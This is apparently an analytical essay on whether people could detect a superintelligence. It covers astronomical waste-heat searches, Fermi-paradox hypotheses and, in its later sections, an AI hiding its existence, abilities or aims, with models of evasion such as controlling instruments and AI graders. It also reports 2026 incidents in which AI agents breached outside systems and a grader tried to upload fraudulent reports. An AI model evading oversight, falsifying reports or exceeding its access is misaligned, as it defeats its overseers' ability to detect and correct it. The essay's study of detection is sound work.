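A superintelligence that was inconspicuous at the start would become obvious if its power use kept doubling. Starting from 946 megawatts, it would use about $10^{15}$ watts after 20 doublings, or about 2 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface. This is comparable to the warming effect of the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air. (Solar power is a partial exception, since much of that sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway.) After seven more doublings, it would use as much power as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. If each doubling took a year, it would be changing the climate within about two decades, and people could tell without instruments that something was wrong.

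### A wave through space

A superintelligence that wanted still more energy would have to leave Earth. In the 1998 debate, Bostrom predicted with "a reasonable degree of confidence" that one would colonize space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He was responding to Vinge's suggestion that other civilizations are too weird to interact with. A superintelligence that kept taking over star systems would be hard to overlook, however strange its thoughts were.

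If the wave started from Earth, the remaining humans would be at its centre. They would have a good chance of seeing the launches, and probably the mining and construction that came first. People in the path of a wave from somewhere else would be much worse off, since the light that carried the news would barely outrun the wave itself. If the wave starts $D$ light years away and travels at a fraction $\beta$ of the speed of light, the time between seeing it start and meeting it is

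$$D \left( \frac{1}{\beta} - 1 \right) \text{ years}.$$

If the wave starts 1,000 light years away and travels at half the speed of light, observers get 1,000 years' notice. They get about 111 years at 90% of light speed and ten years at 99%. If Bostrom's prediction is right, such a superintelligence would therefore be almost impossible to miss in the end, but some observers would find out very late.

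The prediction also assumes that a superintelligence would want what expansion brings. Astronomers have been able to check whether anything elsewhere has expanded like this on a large scale.

### Looking for waste heat around stars

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed searching for other civilizations by the heat they give off. A civilization that needed far more energy than reaches its planet could surround its star with collectors. Astronomers call any such arrangement a Dyson sphere, even if it is only a swarm of satellites. Once the collectors reach a steady temperature, they must give off as much energy as they take in. They absorb visible light and emit mostly infrared. A complete shell around the Sun at the Earth's distance would be about 390 kelvin and shine most brightly at around 7 micrometres.

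Reusing the heat does not get rid of it. Cooper's *In the search for alien life* describes a "Matrioshka brain", made of nested shells, each computing with the heat left over from the shell inside it. The outermost shell would be bigger and cooler than a single shell, but in a steady state it would still have to radiate nearly all the power the star puts out.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) reviews earlier searches for Dyson spheres, which found nothing convincing. One team checked 365 Sun-like stars within about 80 light years, and later another 180 stars, and found no nearly complete sphere. Another researcher went through 11,000 infrared sources and found a few weak candidates. One had the nearly featureless spectrum expected of a Dyson sphere at 376 kelvin, but he concluded that it was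 probably a distant red giant.

The largest search for individual Dyson spheres is Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden. Its first study covered more than 100 million stars and found that, for the kinds of sphere easiest to see, at most about one star in 100,000 could have one. The second study, *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024), started with about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs, or roughly 1,000 light years. It kept the 320,000 or so that WISE, an infrared space telescope, had detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres with no contamination flagged. It compared each of these with 220,745 models of ordinary stars with Dyson spheres at 100 to 700 kelvin that blocked at least a tenth of the star's light.

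About 11,000 stars fitted one of the models well. A neural network removed those that lay in dusty nebulae. Further checks, including visual inspection of the images, left seven candidates. All were red dwarfs, small cool stars that very rarely have enough dust around them to glow like this.

Suazo and colleagues cautioned that brightness measurements alone can rarely prove that a Dyson sphere exists. Other astronomers soon found radio sources close to three of the seven candidates, which is suspicious because red dwarfs seldom emit steady radio waves that strong. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) raises the possibility that all seven are ordinary stars lying in front of distant, dusty galaxies. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) tests this by checking whether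 the infrared glow is centred on the star. It found clear contamination for candidates B and C, suggestive evidence of it for A, marginal evidence for E and F, and no obvious sign for D.

Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, pointed the much sharper James Webb Space Telescope at two of the candidates, D and E, and found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. WISE blurs together anything within about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometres, so it had added the galaxy's light to the star's. At 15 micrometres, star D supplies only about 2% of the combined light. A real Dyson sphere with the inferred temperature would be so close to its star that even Webb could not separate the two. The team found no evidence that either star had any excess heat of its own.

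Zackrisson and colleagues also explain why the earlier estimate of such coincidences was too low. About 12 in a million stars should have a bright enough galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. Suazo's team applied that rate to the roughly 200,000 stars detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three coincidences. But some of those stars may have been detected at those wavelengths only because a galaxy behind them added enough light. Applying the same rate to all 5 million stars gives about 60. Zackrisson and colleagues think 60 is too high, because other steps in the selection would have removed many of these cases, but they consider it entirely possible that faint dusty galaxies account for every candidate.

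The infrared excess was real, and WISE detected it easily, but identifying its source took two years and a far better telescope. People could make the reverse mistake with a superintelligence and attribute its waste heat to a natural source they already knew about.

The search also had a very high detection threshold. A tenth of the light from a star with 1% of the Sun's output is about $4 \times 10^{23}$ watts, some 20 billion times as much power as humanity uses. A civilization orbiting one of those 5 million stars could use a million times as much power as ours, and the search would have missed it.

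### Looking for waste heat in galaxies

If Bostrom's wave is realistic, some galaxies should be full of Dyson spheres. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I* (2014) starts from a similar argument, that a species able to travel between stars should spread through its galaxy quickly compared with the galaxy's age. The paper describes the life that a heat search can find as meeting "a 'physicist's definition' of intelligent life", which includes only life that uses enough energy, however it thinks.

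The Ĝ survey ("G-HAT", for Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies) used WISE to look at about 100,000 galaxies. Griffith and colleagues reported that none was turning more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared heat, and only 50 were bright enough in the infrared that the figure could be above 50%. That brightness is not in itself evidence of a civilization, because dust also absorbs starlight and re-emits it as infrared, and galaxies forming many new stars have plenty of dust. *Searching for Kardashev Type III civilisations from High q-Value Sources* (2021) compares infrared with radio brightness for about 16,000 galaxies and also reports no explicit sign of a galaxy-wide civilization.

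A search that finds nothing can still set a limit on how common such galaxies are. Suppose a fraction $f$ of galaxies would show a signal and astronomers look at $N$ of them. The chance of finding none is

$$(1-f)^N \approx e^{-fN},$$

which drops to 5% when $fN$ is about 3. So, with 95% confidence, $f$ is no more than about $3/N$. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, had usable data on 19,617 galaxies, for which $3/N$ is about 0.015%. They conclude that at most 0.016% of nearby galaxies could be turning 21% or more of a Milky Way's worth of starlight into heat at around 300 kelvin. The figure is slightly higher than $3/N$ because the data on some galaxies were not sensitive enough to count.

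Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, object that this method could never have discovered anything. It treats all of a galaxy's longer-wavelength infrared as possible waste heat, so it can set an upper limit on waste heat but cannot distinguish it from infrared emitted by dust. It also excludes galaxies with the colours of heavy star formation or an active black hole, and a galaxy full of Dyson spheres would have similar colours. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and report that including those galaxies hardly changes their limits. That does not fully answer the objection, because the method gives any galaxy that is bright in the infrared a high upper limit, whatever the source of the infrared.

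Curtis and colleagues used a slower method on far fewer galaxies. For each of the 129, they fitted a model of its stars, dust and central black hole to measurements in 24 wavelength bands, from the ultraviolet to the mid-infrared. The full spectrum helps to distinguish Dyson spheres from dust, because Dyson spheres dim a galaxy's starlight by the same amount of energy that they add in the infrared, while dust has other effects, such as reddening the light from glowing gas. To test what the method could detect, the team added artificial Dyson spheres of various sizes to the data in 1,419 cases and checked how many it recovered. In galaxies with little star formation, it could detect spheres that intercepted as little as 4 to 5% of the starlight.

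None of the 129 real galaxies was better explained with Dyson spheres than without them. Because the sample is so small, up to 2.6% of galaxies could still have spheres that intercept a quarter of their starlight.

Astronomers have not found very cold structures either. Curtis and colleagues describe a 2016 search by Brian Lacki that covered about 3 million galaxies and found none wholly enclosed by a screen only slightly warmer than the background radiation of space.

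These results make it hard to believe that strangeness alone would hide something that took over a large share of a galaxy's starlight. Astronomers could detect its heat from millions of light years away, and the remaining humans would be far closer to a superintelligence that started on Earth. The results do not establish whether a superintelligence exists, since there may be no other civilizations to build one, or they may all use energy sparingly.

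They would not need to know what it was for, either. Steve Croft, a radio astronomer who searches for signs of alien technology, told Cooper that a good enough detector of anomalies could find it even though "we may never comprehend what they're up to". Heat alone will often have a possible natural explanation, as it did with the red dwarfs, but some structures would be much harder to explain that way. Cooper's example is the Klemperer rosette, in which six stars, perhaps alternately heavy and light, circle a common centre on the same orbit. Such a system could not form naturally, so finding one would be strong evidence that a mind had put it there.

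## The case that it would be small, quiet or gone

Searches for waste heat can only find civilizations that use enormous amounts of energy, so they would miss a superintelligence that used little energy or had left. Most arguments for expecting either come from attempts to resolve the Fermi paradox. They are about alien minds and may not apply to a mind that people built.

### Going inward

The futurist John Smart's journal article *The transcension hypothesis* claims that sufficiently advanced civilizations "invariably leave our universe". Smart (2021) recalls in *The Goodness of the Universe* that he first presented the hypothesis to an academic audience at a Royal Society conference in 2010.

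Smart starts from a trend he calls STEM compression, in which technology does more with less space, time, energy and matter. He expects the trend to carry civilizations into "inner space", where computing becomes ever denser, until they end up in something like a black hole. To explain why every civilization would do this, he compares the universe to a growing organism. Identical twins differ in many details but develop through the same stages, and Smart thinks transcension, his name for this move inward, is such a stage.

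Biologists know that twins go through the same stages of development because they have watched many twins grow up, but nobody has watched a second universe or seen any civilization transcend. Smart also draws on the idea that universes reproduce through black holes, which Smithsonian magazine's *Earth’s Organisms Developed Via Evolution* describes as a niche view that is far from proven.

Even a civilization that turned itself into a black hole would leave traces. If the whole Earth became a black hole, it would be about 9 millimetres in radius, but the Moon would keep orbiting it because its mass would be the same. A black hole with the mass of a small mountain, about $10^{12}$ kilograms, would have very little gravity, but according to Stephen Hawking's theory it would emit hundreds of megawatts or more of radiation. A small civilization also wouldn't necessarily use little energy. Centauri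 Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, describes the philosopher Clément Vidal's work on possible civilizations that operate at tiny scales and still use as much power as a star puts out.

The Nobel Prize-winning physicist Frank Wilczek also expects advanced minds to be small, because of the speed of light. In a newspaper column that Centauri Dreams quotes, he considers a computer that takes ten billion steps a second. Light travels just over an inch between steps, so parts further apart than that cannot exchange signals within a single step. A signal would take more than 400 million steps to cross the diameter of the Earth. Wilczek concludes that minds that want to be both quick and coherent would stay small. Rough Type's *AI* quotes him as saying that they would "expand inward" and might just want to be left alone. He also thinks that the most advanced quantum computers would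 work best in cold, dark places, which suggests looking for them between the stars.

Being small, fast and cold at once is difficult, though. In space, a machine can only get rid of heat by radiating it, and the power it radiates grows with the fourth power of its temperature. The Landauer limit grows only in proportion to temperature. For a machine with surface area $A$,

$$\text{erasures per second} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma A T^4}{kT \ln 2} \;\propto\; T^3,$$

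where $\sigma$ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. A sphere 3 centimetres across at 300 kelvin radiates about 1.3 watts, which pays for at most $4.5 \times 10^{20}$ erasures a second. That is enough for 45,000 human-like minds, if each needs the $10^{16}$ erasures a second assumed earlier. At 3 kelvin the same sphere could manage a millionth as many, which is less than a twentieth of what one such mind needs. Steps that erase nothing do not count towards the limit, so a cold machine could do more thinking than this suggests, but only if it rarely had to erase anything.

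The warm sphere is the best case for a small superintelligence, because nobody would notice 1.3 watts. But the speed of light is only a reason for a mind to keep its thinking parts together. As a reader commenting on Wilczek's column pointed out, a compact brain does not need a compact body. The mind could still build mines, telescopes or a million other small minds. Anyone who expects it to do none of this is guessing that it would want to be left alone.

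### Indistinguishable from nature

In *The Deepening Paradox* (2011), the science-fiction writer Karl Schroeder revises Arthur C. Clarke's line about magic to say that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from Nature. He reasons that searches for alien civilizations are really searches for waste heat, waste light and stray radio signals. Technology tends to become more efficient, so an old civilization would waste almost nothing, its machines would come close to equilibrium with their surroundings, and its economy would work like an ecology. From a distance it would look like an empty or wild planet. According to Centauri Dreams' *Stapledon's Hawk* (2022), the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković discusses Schroeder's ideas at length in his survey of answers to the Fermi paradox.

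Efficiency alone would not make a civilization look empty, since all the energy it used would still end up as heat. It would also have to use little energy, or live on energy already flowing through its surroundings, as a forest lives on sunlight. But forests are easy to see, and astronomers on another planet might be able to tell that there is life on Earth from the oxygen in its air. If somebody had designed the forest, the astronomers could miss that, so Schroeder's idea is mainly about whether observers would recognize a civilization's work as designed.

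Schroeder suggested a different ending in an earlier version, which Ćirković's essay *Permanence* examines. Toolmaking intelligence is an adaptation, and a species can lose an adaptation it no longer needs. Its descendants would survive, but not as a superintelligence. Schroeder now accepts that this does not solve the paradox, because a civilization could send out self-reproducing probes that outlived it. He cites Keith Wiley's estimate that hundreds to billions of such probes should already be in our solar system, and answers that perhaps we don't know what to look for.

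The Polish writer Stanisław Lem took the idea furthest in "The New Cosmogony", a story in the form of a Nobel Prize lecture. *Stanisław Lem the Player* (2021) describes it as an explanation of the silence of the universe. The fictional physicist Alfred Testa revives the forgotten theory of Aristides Acheropoulos, who held that the oldest civilizations had long since stopped using machines and had learned to change the laws of physics. In this theory, the laws of nature are the result of those changes, and astronomers can't pick out anything artificial in the sky because everything they see is artificial. In the Czech translation, *Nova kosmogonie*, Testa admits that a historian of science called the theory a half-literary fantasy that Acheropoulos himself did not believe.

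Physicists in Lem's universe detect the work of these civilizations in every experiment. They cannot attribute it to anyone, because they have no unaltered universe to compare theirs with. This is an extreme form of Vinge's suggestion that people might mistake superhumans for a force of nature.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose that old civilizations have already spread across large parts of the universe and are now sleeping until the universe gets colder, as aestivating animals sleep through a hot summer.

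They would wait because of the Landauer limit, under which the same energy allows twice as many erasures at half the temperature. The radiation left over from the Big Bang now keeps space at about 2.7 kelvin, where one joule allows about $4 \times 10^{22}$ erasures. This radiation cools as the universe expands, and will approach a floor of about $2.7 \times 10^{-30}$ kelvin in 1.4 trillion years, when one joule would allow $10^{30}$ times as many. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that converting the Earth's mass to energy then would power more computation than converting the whole observable universe today.

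A civilization could not get the same saving today by refrigerating its computers, because cooling a computer below its surroundings takes energy. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, does not remove the need to save energy either, because heat and quantum effects cause errors, and correcting them requires erasing bits. The sleepers would not have to wait until the universe stops cooling, because further cooling no longer reduces the error rate below about $10^{-8}$ kelvin, which the universe will reach in 270 billion years. At that temperature, one joule could erase about 270 million times as many bits as it can now.

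Sandberg and colleagues argue that the sleepers would have little need to put out the stars to save fuel. A typical star turns less than 0.1% of its mass into light over its lifetime, so a civilization that could later turn the rest into energy would lose little by letting it burn. It could lose more when galaxies collide, because collisions can throw out much of their dark matter. A civilization that valued this matter might move galaxies out of each other's way, which by the paper's estimate could shine as brightly as 500 trillion suns for a billion years. Astronomers see nothing like this, so any sleepers must not care about that matter. A LessWrong post that shares the paper's title, *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, accepts the physics but argues that the conclusion is probably wrong, because sleepers would still want to collect cosmic dust and round up stars that might escape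 from their galaxies.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, dispute the reason for waiting. Charles Bennett is a pioneer of reversible computing, and Hanson is the economist who organized the 1998 debate on Vinge. The three argue that erasing a bit requires moving its disorder somewhere else, which does not always take an amount of energy set by the temperature of space. If the disorder goes into the background radiation, the energy needed depends on how cold that radiation is. But a civilization could also move the disorder into anything that has not yet reached equilibrium, and the universe is full of such things.

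Take two blocks of rock, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 100, each of which needs $C = 1{,}000$ joules to warm by one degree. An engine can run on the heat that flows from the hot block to the cold one, and use the work to erase bits, putting their disorder into the cold block. This continues until both blocks are at 250 kelvin. The number of bits erased is at most

$$N = \frac{C}{k \ln 2} \, \ln \frac{(T_1 + T_2)^2}{4\,T_1 T_2} \approx 4.7 \times 10^{25}.$$

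The formula does not include the temperature of space, so a civilization could do this today and get as many erasures as it would in a trillion years. The blocks would also still hold all their energy, so the civilization could use them again when the universe was colder.

By this reasoning, waiting is worthwhile only once a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference within it. If it had used up the differences but could still get more matter, it could build an insulated box and trap some of the background radiation inside. The trapped radiation would be colder than the matter the civilization already had, so an engine could run on that difference immediately and put the disorder into the box instead of open space. More matter would allow more boxes, so the cooling of the universe gives a civilization another reason to take over as much matter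 as it can. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies the expanding universe, and that a more realistic one might undermine both their argument and the one they criticize.

I find this reply convincing. Stars are pouring light into space, which uses up the kind of difference that a patient civilization would want to keep. The sky is full of stars, which suggests that no nearby civilization is maximizing computation, awake or asleep. The reply doesn't rule out a civilization that sleeps for some reason other than the factor of $10^{30}$. Bennett and colleagues add, perhaps half in jest, that dark matter might be mass that a powerful civilization has put into storage. If so, astronomers detected the stored mass long ago by its gravity but have not attributed it to a civilization.

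### One exception is enough

These explanations all have to hold for every civilization, or nearly every one. Sandberg and colleagues concede that "it only takes one unusual civilization" for such an explanation to fail, and that one group within a civilization would be enough. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) likewise argues that if 99% of civilizations destroyed themselves, the remaining 1% would still leave the paradox almost unchanged.

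Suppose there have been 1,000 advanced civilizations within view, and each had a 1% chance of expanding conspicuously. The chance that none did is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. For even a 50% chance that none expanded, each would need a 99.93% chance of staying quiet. Hanson and three colleagues argue along similar lines in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that quiet civilizations are probably rare. If expansive civilizations develop out of quiet ones, many quiet ones should have produced some that expanded.

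Sandberg and colleagues answer that an old civilization could keep everyone else quiet. Before going to sleep, it would leave machines to stop latecomers from using up its resources, for instance by preventing them from launching self-reproducing probes. This would explain why there are no exceptions nearby, but it would also make the civilization easier to notice, because people who tried to launch such a probe would find that something kept stopping them.

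The other difficulty is that a sky with no civilizations looks the same as one with quiet civilizations. Schroeder suggests that the silence may be "positive data" about where technology leads. Suppose someone gives equal odds to three possibilities: there are no other civilizations, there are quiet ones, or there are expansive ones. Silence is certain in the first two cases and has, say, a 10% chance in the third. After observing a silent sky, this person should put about 48% on no civilizations, 48% on quiet ones and 5% on expansive ones. The silence is evidence against expansive civilizations, but it doesn't favour quiet ones over none. Schroeder partly allows for this by making his conclusion depend on life turning out to be common.

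*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* argues that scientists know too little about the origins of life and intelligence to call it unlikely that we are alone in the observable universe. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, favors the possibility that the galaxy holds a modest number of civilizations, none with very advanced technology. Searches for radio signals have covered too little to settle the matter. The astronomer Jill Tarter compared them to dipping a single glass into the ocean to find out whether it contains fish (Taipei Times, 2026).

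### *Marooned in Realtime*

Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime* is about people left behind on Earth. Its characters have travelled into the future inside "bobbles", spherical force fields in which time stands still, and come out to find that everyone else vanished in the 23rd century. Fifty million years later, according to Kirkus Reviews, Yelen Korolev is trying to gather enough survivors to start again.

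The survivors cannot agree on what happened. One blames an alien invasion, while others think humanity killed itself or moved on to something greater. The last people to enter their bobbles remember progress getting faster and faster, which is the best clue anyone has. The novel never settles the question, though SF Encyclopedia reads it as implying that humanity went through a singularity and disappeared into transcendence.

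So the survivors know that something enormous happened, but cannot tell whether a mind was behind it. This is mostly because they were all in bobbles when it happened. By the time they came out, the continents had moved and the ruins that might have shown whether there had been a war or a departure had worn away. Somebody who had stayed outside could have watched. SF Encyclopedia mentions Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005), in which characters see the solar system turned into a Matrioshka brain. Vinge's story shows how hard it would be to reconstruct a singularity afterwards, which is a much weaker claim than that people living through one could not observe it.

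### A known starting point

An alien superintelligence could have become small and quiet a billion years before anyone on Earth looked for one. One built on Earth would have to do so in front of the people who built it. People would know which company had trained it, in which buildings and on which chips, and would have records of what it could do.

Centauri Dreams raises a related problem for Wilczek. Even if advanced minds are nearly invisible, the biological societies before them should have left traces, unless that stage was very short. Human society is at that stage now. A superintelligence that wanted Wilczek's small, efficient hardware would need somebody to make it, and one that wanted to live between the stars would need a rocket. People might not understand what either was for, but they would probably know about the factory and the launch.

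The idea that old minds are hidden in physical law also applies less well here. Physicists have measured many constants of nature to high precision. If a superintelligence altered one of them next year, they could compare the new value with the old one, which Lem's physicists could not do.

Software also leaves differently from a person, because it moves by being copied. The original stays where it was unless something deletes it. If it stays, its builders still have the superintelligence and can run it again. If it is deleted, they can see that it is gone, and they may have backups.

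Suppose they run it again and it falls silent again. A system that does nothing is no use to a company that spent billions of dollars on it, so the company and its competitors would change their training until they got systems that kept working. Developers would be selecting against quiet superintelligences, and a single success would give people a conspicuous one. A quiet superintelligence could prevent this only by interfering with every other project, much as the guards in the aestivation hypothesis would. People would then see one project after another fail, although they might put it down to bad luck.

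All this assumes that the builders knew the system was a superintelligence. If they had mistaken it for an ordinary model, they might have shut it down as a disappointment and never checked whether a copy was running elsewhere on a few watts of power.

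## The case that it would hide on purpose

A superintelligence might encourage its builders to mistake it for an ordinary model. It would then be hiding, even though they knew the system existed and read its answers every day.

A system can hide its existence, its ability or its aims. A copy running on a machine that nobody knows about hides its existence, and only this kind of hiding keeps people from detecting a system. A system that does badly on tests on purpose hides its ability, so people fail to recognize it. One that behaves well until it has a chance to do otherwise hides its aims, so people fail to understand it.

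### Reasons to hide

The obvious reason to hide is that people could switch the system off, retrain it or take away its computers. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarizes his four-phase account of how an AI might take over the world. First, researchers build a "seed" AI that gets better at improving itself. The AI then takes over most of that work, and an intelligence explosion follows. In the third phase, covert preparation, it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be nice and, if need be, escapes from human control. It acts openly only in the fourth phase.

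The researchers in this scenario know that the AI exists and have watched it improve, so it mainly hides its aims. It has a reason to hide them only while people can still stop it.

IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* points out that a digital mind need not age, and argues that it might prefer to act covertly and with restraint for much longer than people usually plan ahead.

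Yudkowsky pictures "slow motion doom" as a period in which an AI completely conceals any hostile actions. He also thinks people could not verify that a superintelligence would keep a promise once they could no longer threaten it. If he is right, even a well-meaning superintelligence might have a reason to hide, because it could not prove it was safe to leave running.

A superintelligence might also hide to avoid disturbing people. Biologists watch birds from behind a screen because birds behave differently when they notice an observer. The people in Vinge's most hopeful scenario, who seem to be masters of godlike slaves, might be less content if they learned that they were not in control. Unlike fear of interference, this motive would not fade as the system grew stronger, so it could lead the system to hide permanently.

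But a system can leave people alone without hiding from them. India forbids visits to North Sentinel Island, partly so that the islanders can live undisturbed, yet the islanders have seen Indian boats and helicopters. Many people would also object to being deceived about something this important, even for their own good, and a considerate superintelligence would have to consider that.

### Reasons not to hide

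A system with nothing to fear from people does not need to hide from them, just as people do not hide from ants. Hiding would also prevent it from openly buying chips, hiring staff or building power stations, which people could help it do if they knew about it and found it useful.

Suppose people who knew about the system would have a probability $q$ of stopping it, and that being stopped would cost it $L$. If hiding removed this risk completely, it would be worth the cost $c$ only when

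$$c < qL.$$

Suppose $L$ is 1,000 units. If people have a 10% chance of stopping the system, it should be willing to give up as much as 100 units to stay hidden. If it becomes strong enough to cut that chance to 0.01%, hiding is worth no more than 0.1 units. A very strong system with modest projects might still hide, because it could do so while sacrificing almost nothing. One that wanted to cover the Earth with computers would have to give up far more than hiding is worth.

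Bostrom's covert phase also requires an AI that is good enough at deception to fool its makers but not yet strong enough to ignore them. Before that, it would probably be a clumsy liar, and people might catch it. A very fast intelligence explosion could shorten the clumsy stage, but the AI would then also need to hide for less time. It would hide for decades only if something held it back that long. It might, for example, be waiting for people to build enough robots and automated factories for it to manage without them.

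If there were several superintelligences, one might hide because it feared the others rather than people. As a side effect, people would not notice it either.

### How long could it stay hidden?

Suppose that people have a 1% chance of discovering the system each day, and that each day's chance is independent of what happened before. The probability that it stays hidden for $n$ days is

$$P(n) = (1 - 0.01)^n.$$

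This gives the system a chance of about 0.37 of lasting 100 days and 0.03 of lasting a year. It has an even chance of lasting 69 days, and its chance of lasting ten years is about $10^{-16}$. For an even chance of lasting thirty years, it would have to cut the daily risk from 1% to about 0.006%, or 1 in 16,000.

Staying hidden gets harder as the system grows. If it ran five copies on separate machines, each with its own 1% daily risk of discovery, the chance that they all stayed hidden for 100 days would be only 0.7%. A system preparing to take over would presumably want more copies, money and equipment, all of which people might notice.

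The model's weak point is its assumption that the risk of detection each day is independent of the day before. If an electricity company overlooks an unexplained demand today, it will probably overlook it tomorrow too, since it will be using the same meters and procedures. A capable system could also tamper with the meters. Controlling what people's instruments show them would be the surest way to stay hidden for decades, and it could keep the daily risk close to zero.

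Many of those instruments are computers, and some are AI systems. AI companies use models as automated graders, which judge how other models behaved in training and in tests. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a case from 6 October 2026 in which one of OpenAI's graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings in an evaluation. In another case, a grader did not consistently flag a model that had got past the access controls on a government website. A superintelligence would need failures of this kind to stay hidden for long, although OpenAI found both problems and, as far as anyone knows, neither grader was part of a plan to hide one.

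A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a superintelligence is hiding. There is a 90% chance that the instruments are honest and give people their 1% a day, and a 10% chance that the system controls them and people will never find it. The probability that it stays hidden for a year is now

$$0.9 \times 0.99^{365} + 0.1 \approx 0.12,$$

about five times as high as before. Nearly all of the 0.12 comes from the case in which the system controls the instruments. So if a superintelligence had in fact stayed hidden for a year, the chance that it controlled the instruments would have risen from 10% to about 81%.

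A superintelligence would find it difficult to control every instrument. A program can falsify the reading on a digital meter, but it can't easily change a paper record or stop a neighbour from hearing the cooling fans. The superintelligence would also have to fool people, or make sure nobody thought to check.

### Can current models tell when they are being tested?

A system that hid its ability or its aims would have to behave differently when people were checking, so it would need to know when they were. Researchers call a model's awareness that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

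*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for differences in how six models with publicly available weights, ranging from 7 to 49 billion parameters, represent tests and ordinary use. All six represented them differently in at least one layer. This shows that the models contain the information, but not that it affects their behavior. The study treats what a model represents, what it states in its output and what influences that output as separate things to measure.

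Models differ in how often they say they suspect a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested whether models exploit loopholes in their tasks, and found that leading models sometimes wrote that they might be in a test, but extremely rarely. The paper calls this rate a lower bound, since a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to say whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. If the model had not mentioned its suspicions, it might have received a clean assessment that meant very little.

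Models also misjudge whether they are being tested. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a set-up mistake, they did have access. They reached the computers of real organizations and, for much of the time, took them for part of the exercise. One model, Mythos 5, correctly reasoned that its next action would be a real attack if it was on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was not on the real internet, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the scene was staged.

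A system trying to hide would need to be much better at telling tests from the real world. It would reveal itself if it mistook a test for the real world, and it would miss opportunities if it made the opposite mistake.

### How long people took to notice the incidents of 2026

Anthropic's case was one of several in 2026 in which AI models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers. The models were not superintelligent, and Anthropic saw no evidence that its models had been pursuing their own goals. The cases show how long people can take to notice an AI system even when it may not be trying to hide.

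Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, quickly noticed that it had been attacked. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* dates the attack to 11 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that on 16 July Hugging Face announced an attack "by an autonomous AI agent", without knowing which AI it was or who was responsible.

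OpenAI did not know either. According to the programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI began investigating a related problem on its own network on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realized only then that its own models had carried out the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July.

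The Australian government took much longer to find out that an OpenAI agent had got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was assigned to research medical spending and retrieved public and non-public data on 19 June. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs. On 10 September it emailed the responsible agency at an address for public tip-offs, and nobody read the message until the following afternoon. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government would also investigate why its own systems had failed to detect the breach. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

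Google's case resembles Anthropic's. The security company Irregular ran the tests for both, and Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that its chief executive blamed a configuration error at his own company, not models subverting safeguards. Google's Gemini model got into three companies' systems in May. Google said it detected this in July, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Irregular told Google at the end of that month. Google informed the three companies but did not tell the public until a newspaper reported the story, because it did not think the incidents required disclosure.

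| Incident | Act | Discovery | Public disclosure | Time from act to disclosure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI) | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | 5 days; 10 days until OpenAI named its models | Tom's Hardware, The Record, Willison |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | 97 days | Information Age, Cyprus Mail |
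| Anthropic's tests | April onwards | 24 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Anthropic |
| Google's tests | May | July | 18 September | About 4 months | The Brussels Times, The Irish Times |

Hugging Face is the only affected organization in the table known to have caught the activity on its own. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations its models had got into, and neither had noticed.

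The discoveries also came in a cluster. Anthropic began its review on 23 July because OpenAI had made its announcement two days earlier, and Irregular told Google about the Gemini incidents after learning of the attack on Hugging Face. A constant 1% chance of discovery per day is therefore a poor description, because people had little chance of discovering what had happened for weeks or months, until somebody decided to look and discovery became almost certain.

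The records had been there all along. Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had got into a real organization's systems. Someone who read 100 of those runs a day, chosen at random, would have had a daily chance of about

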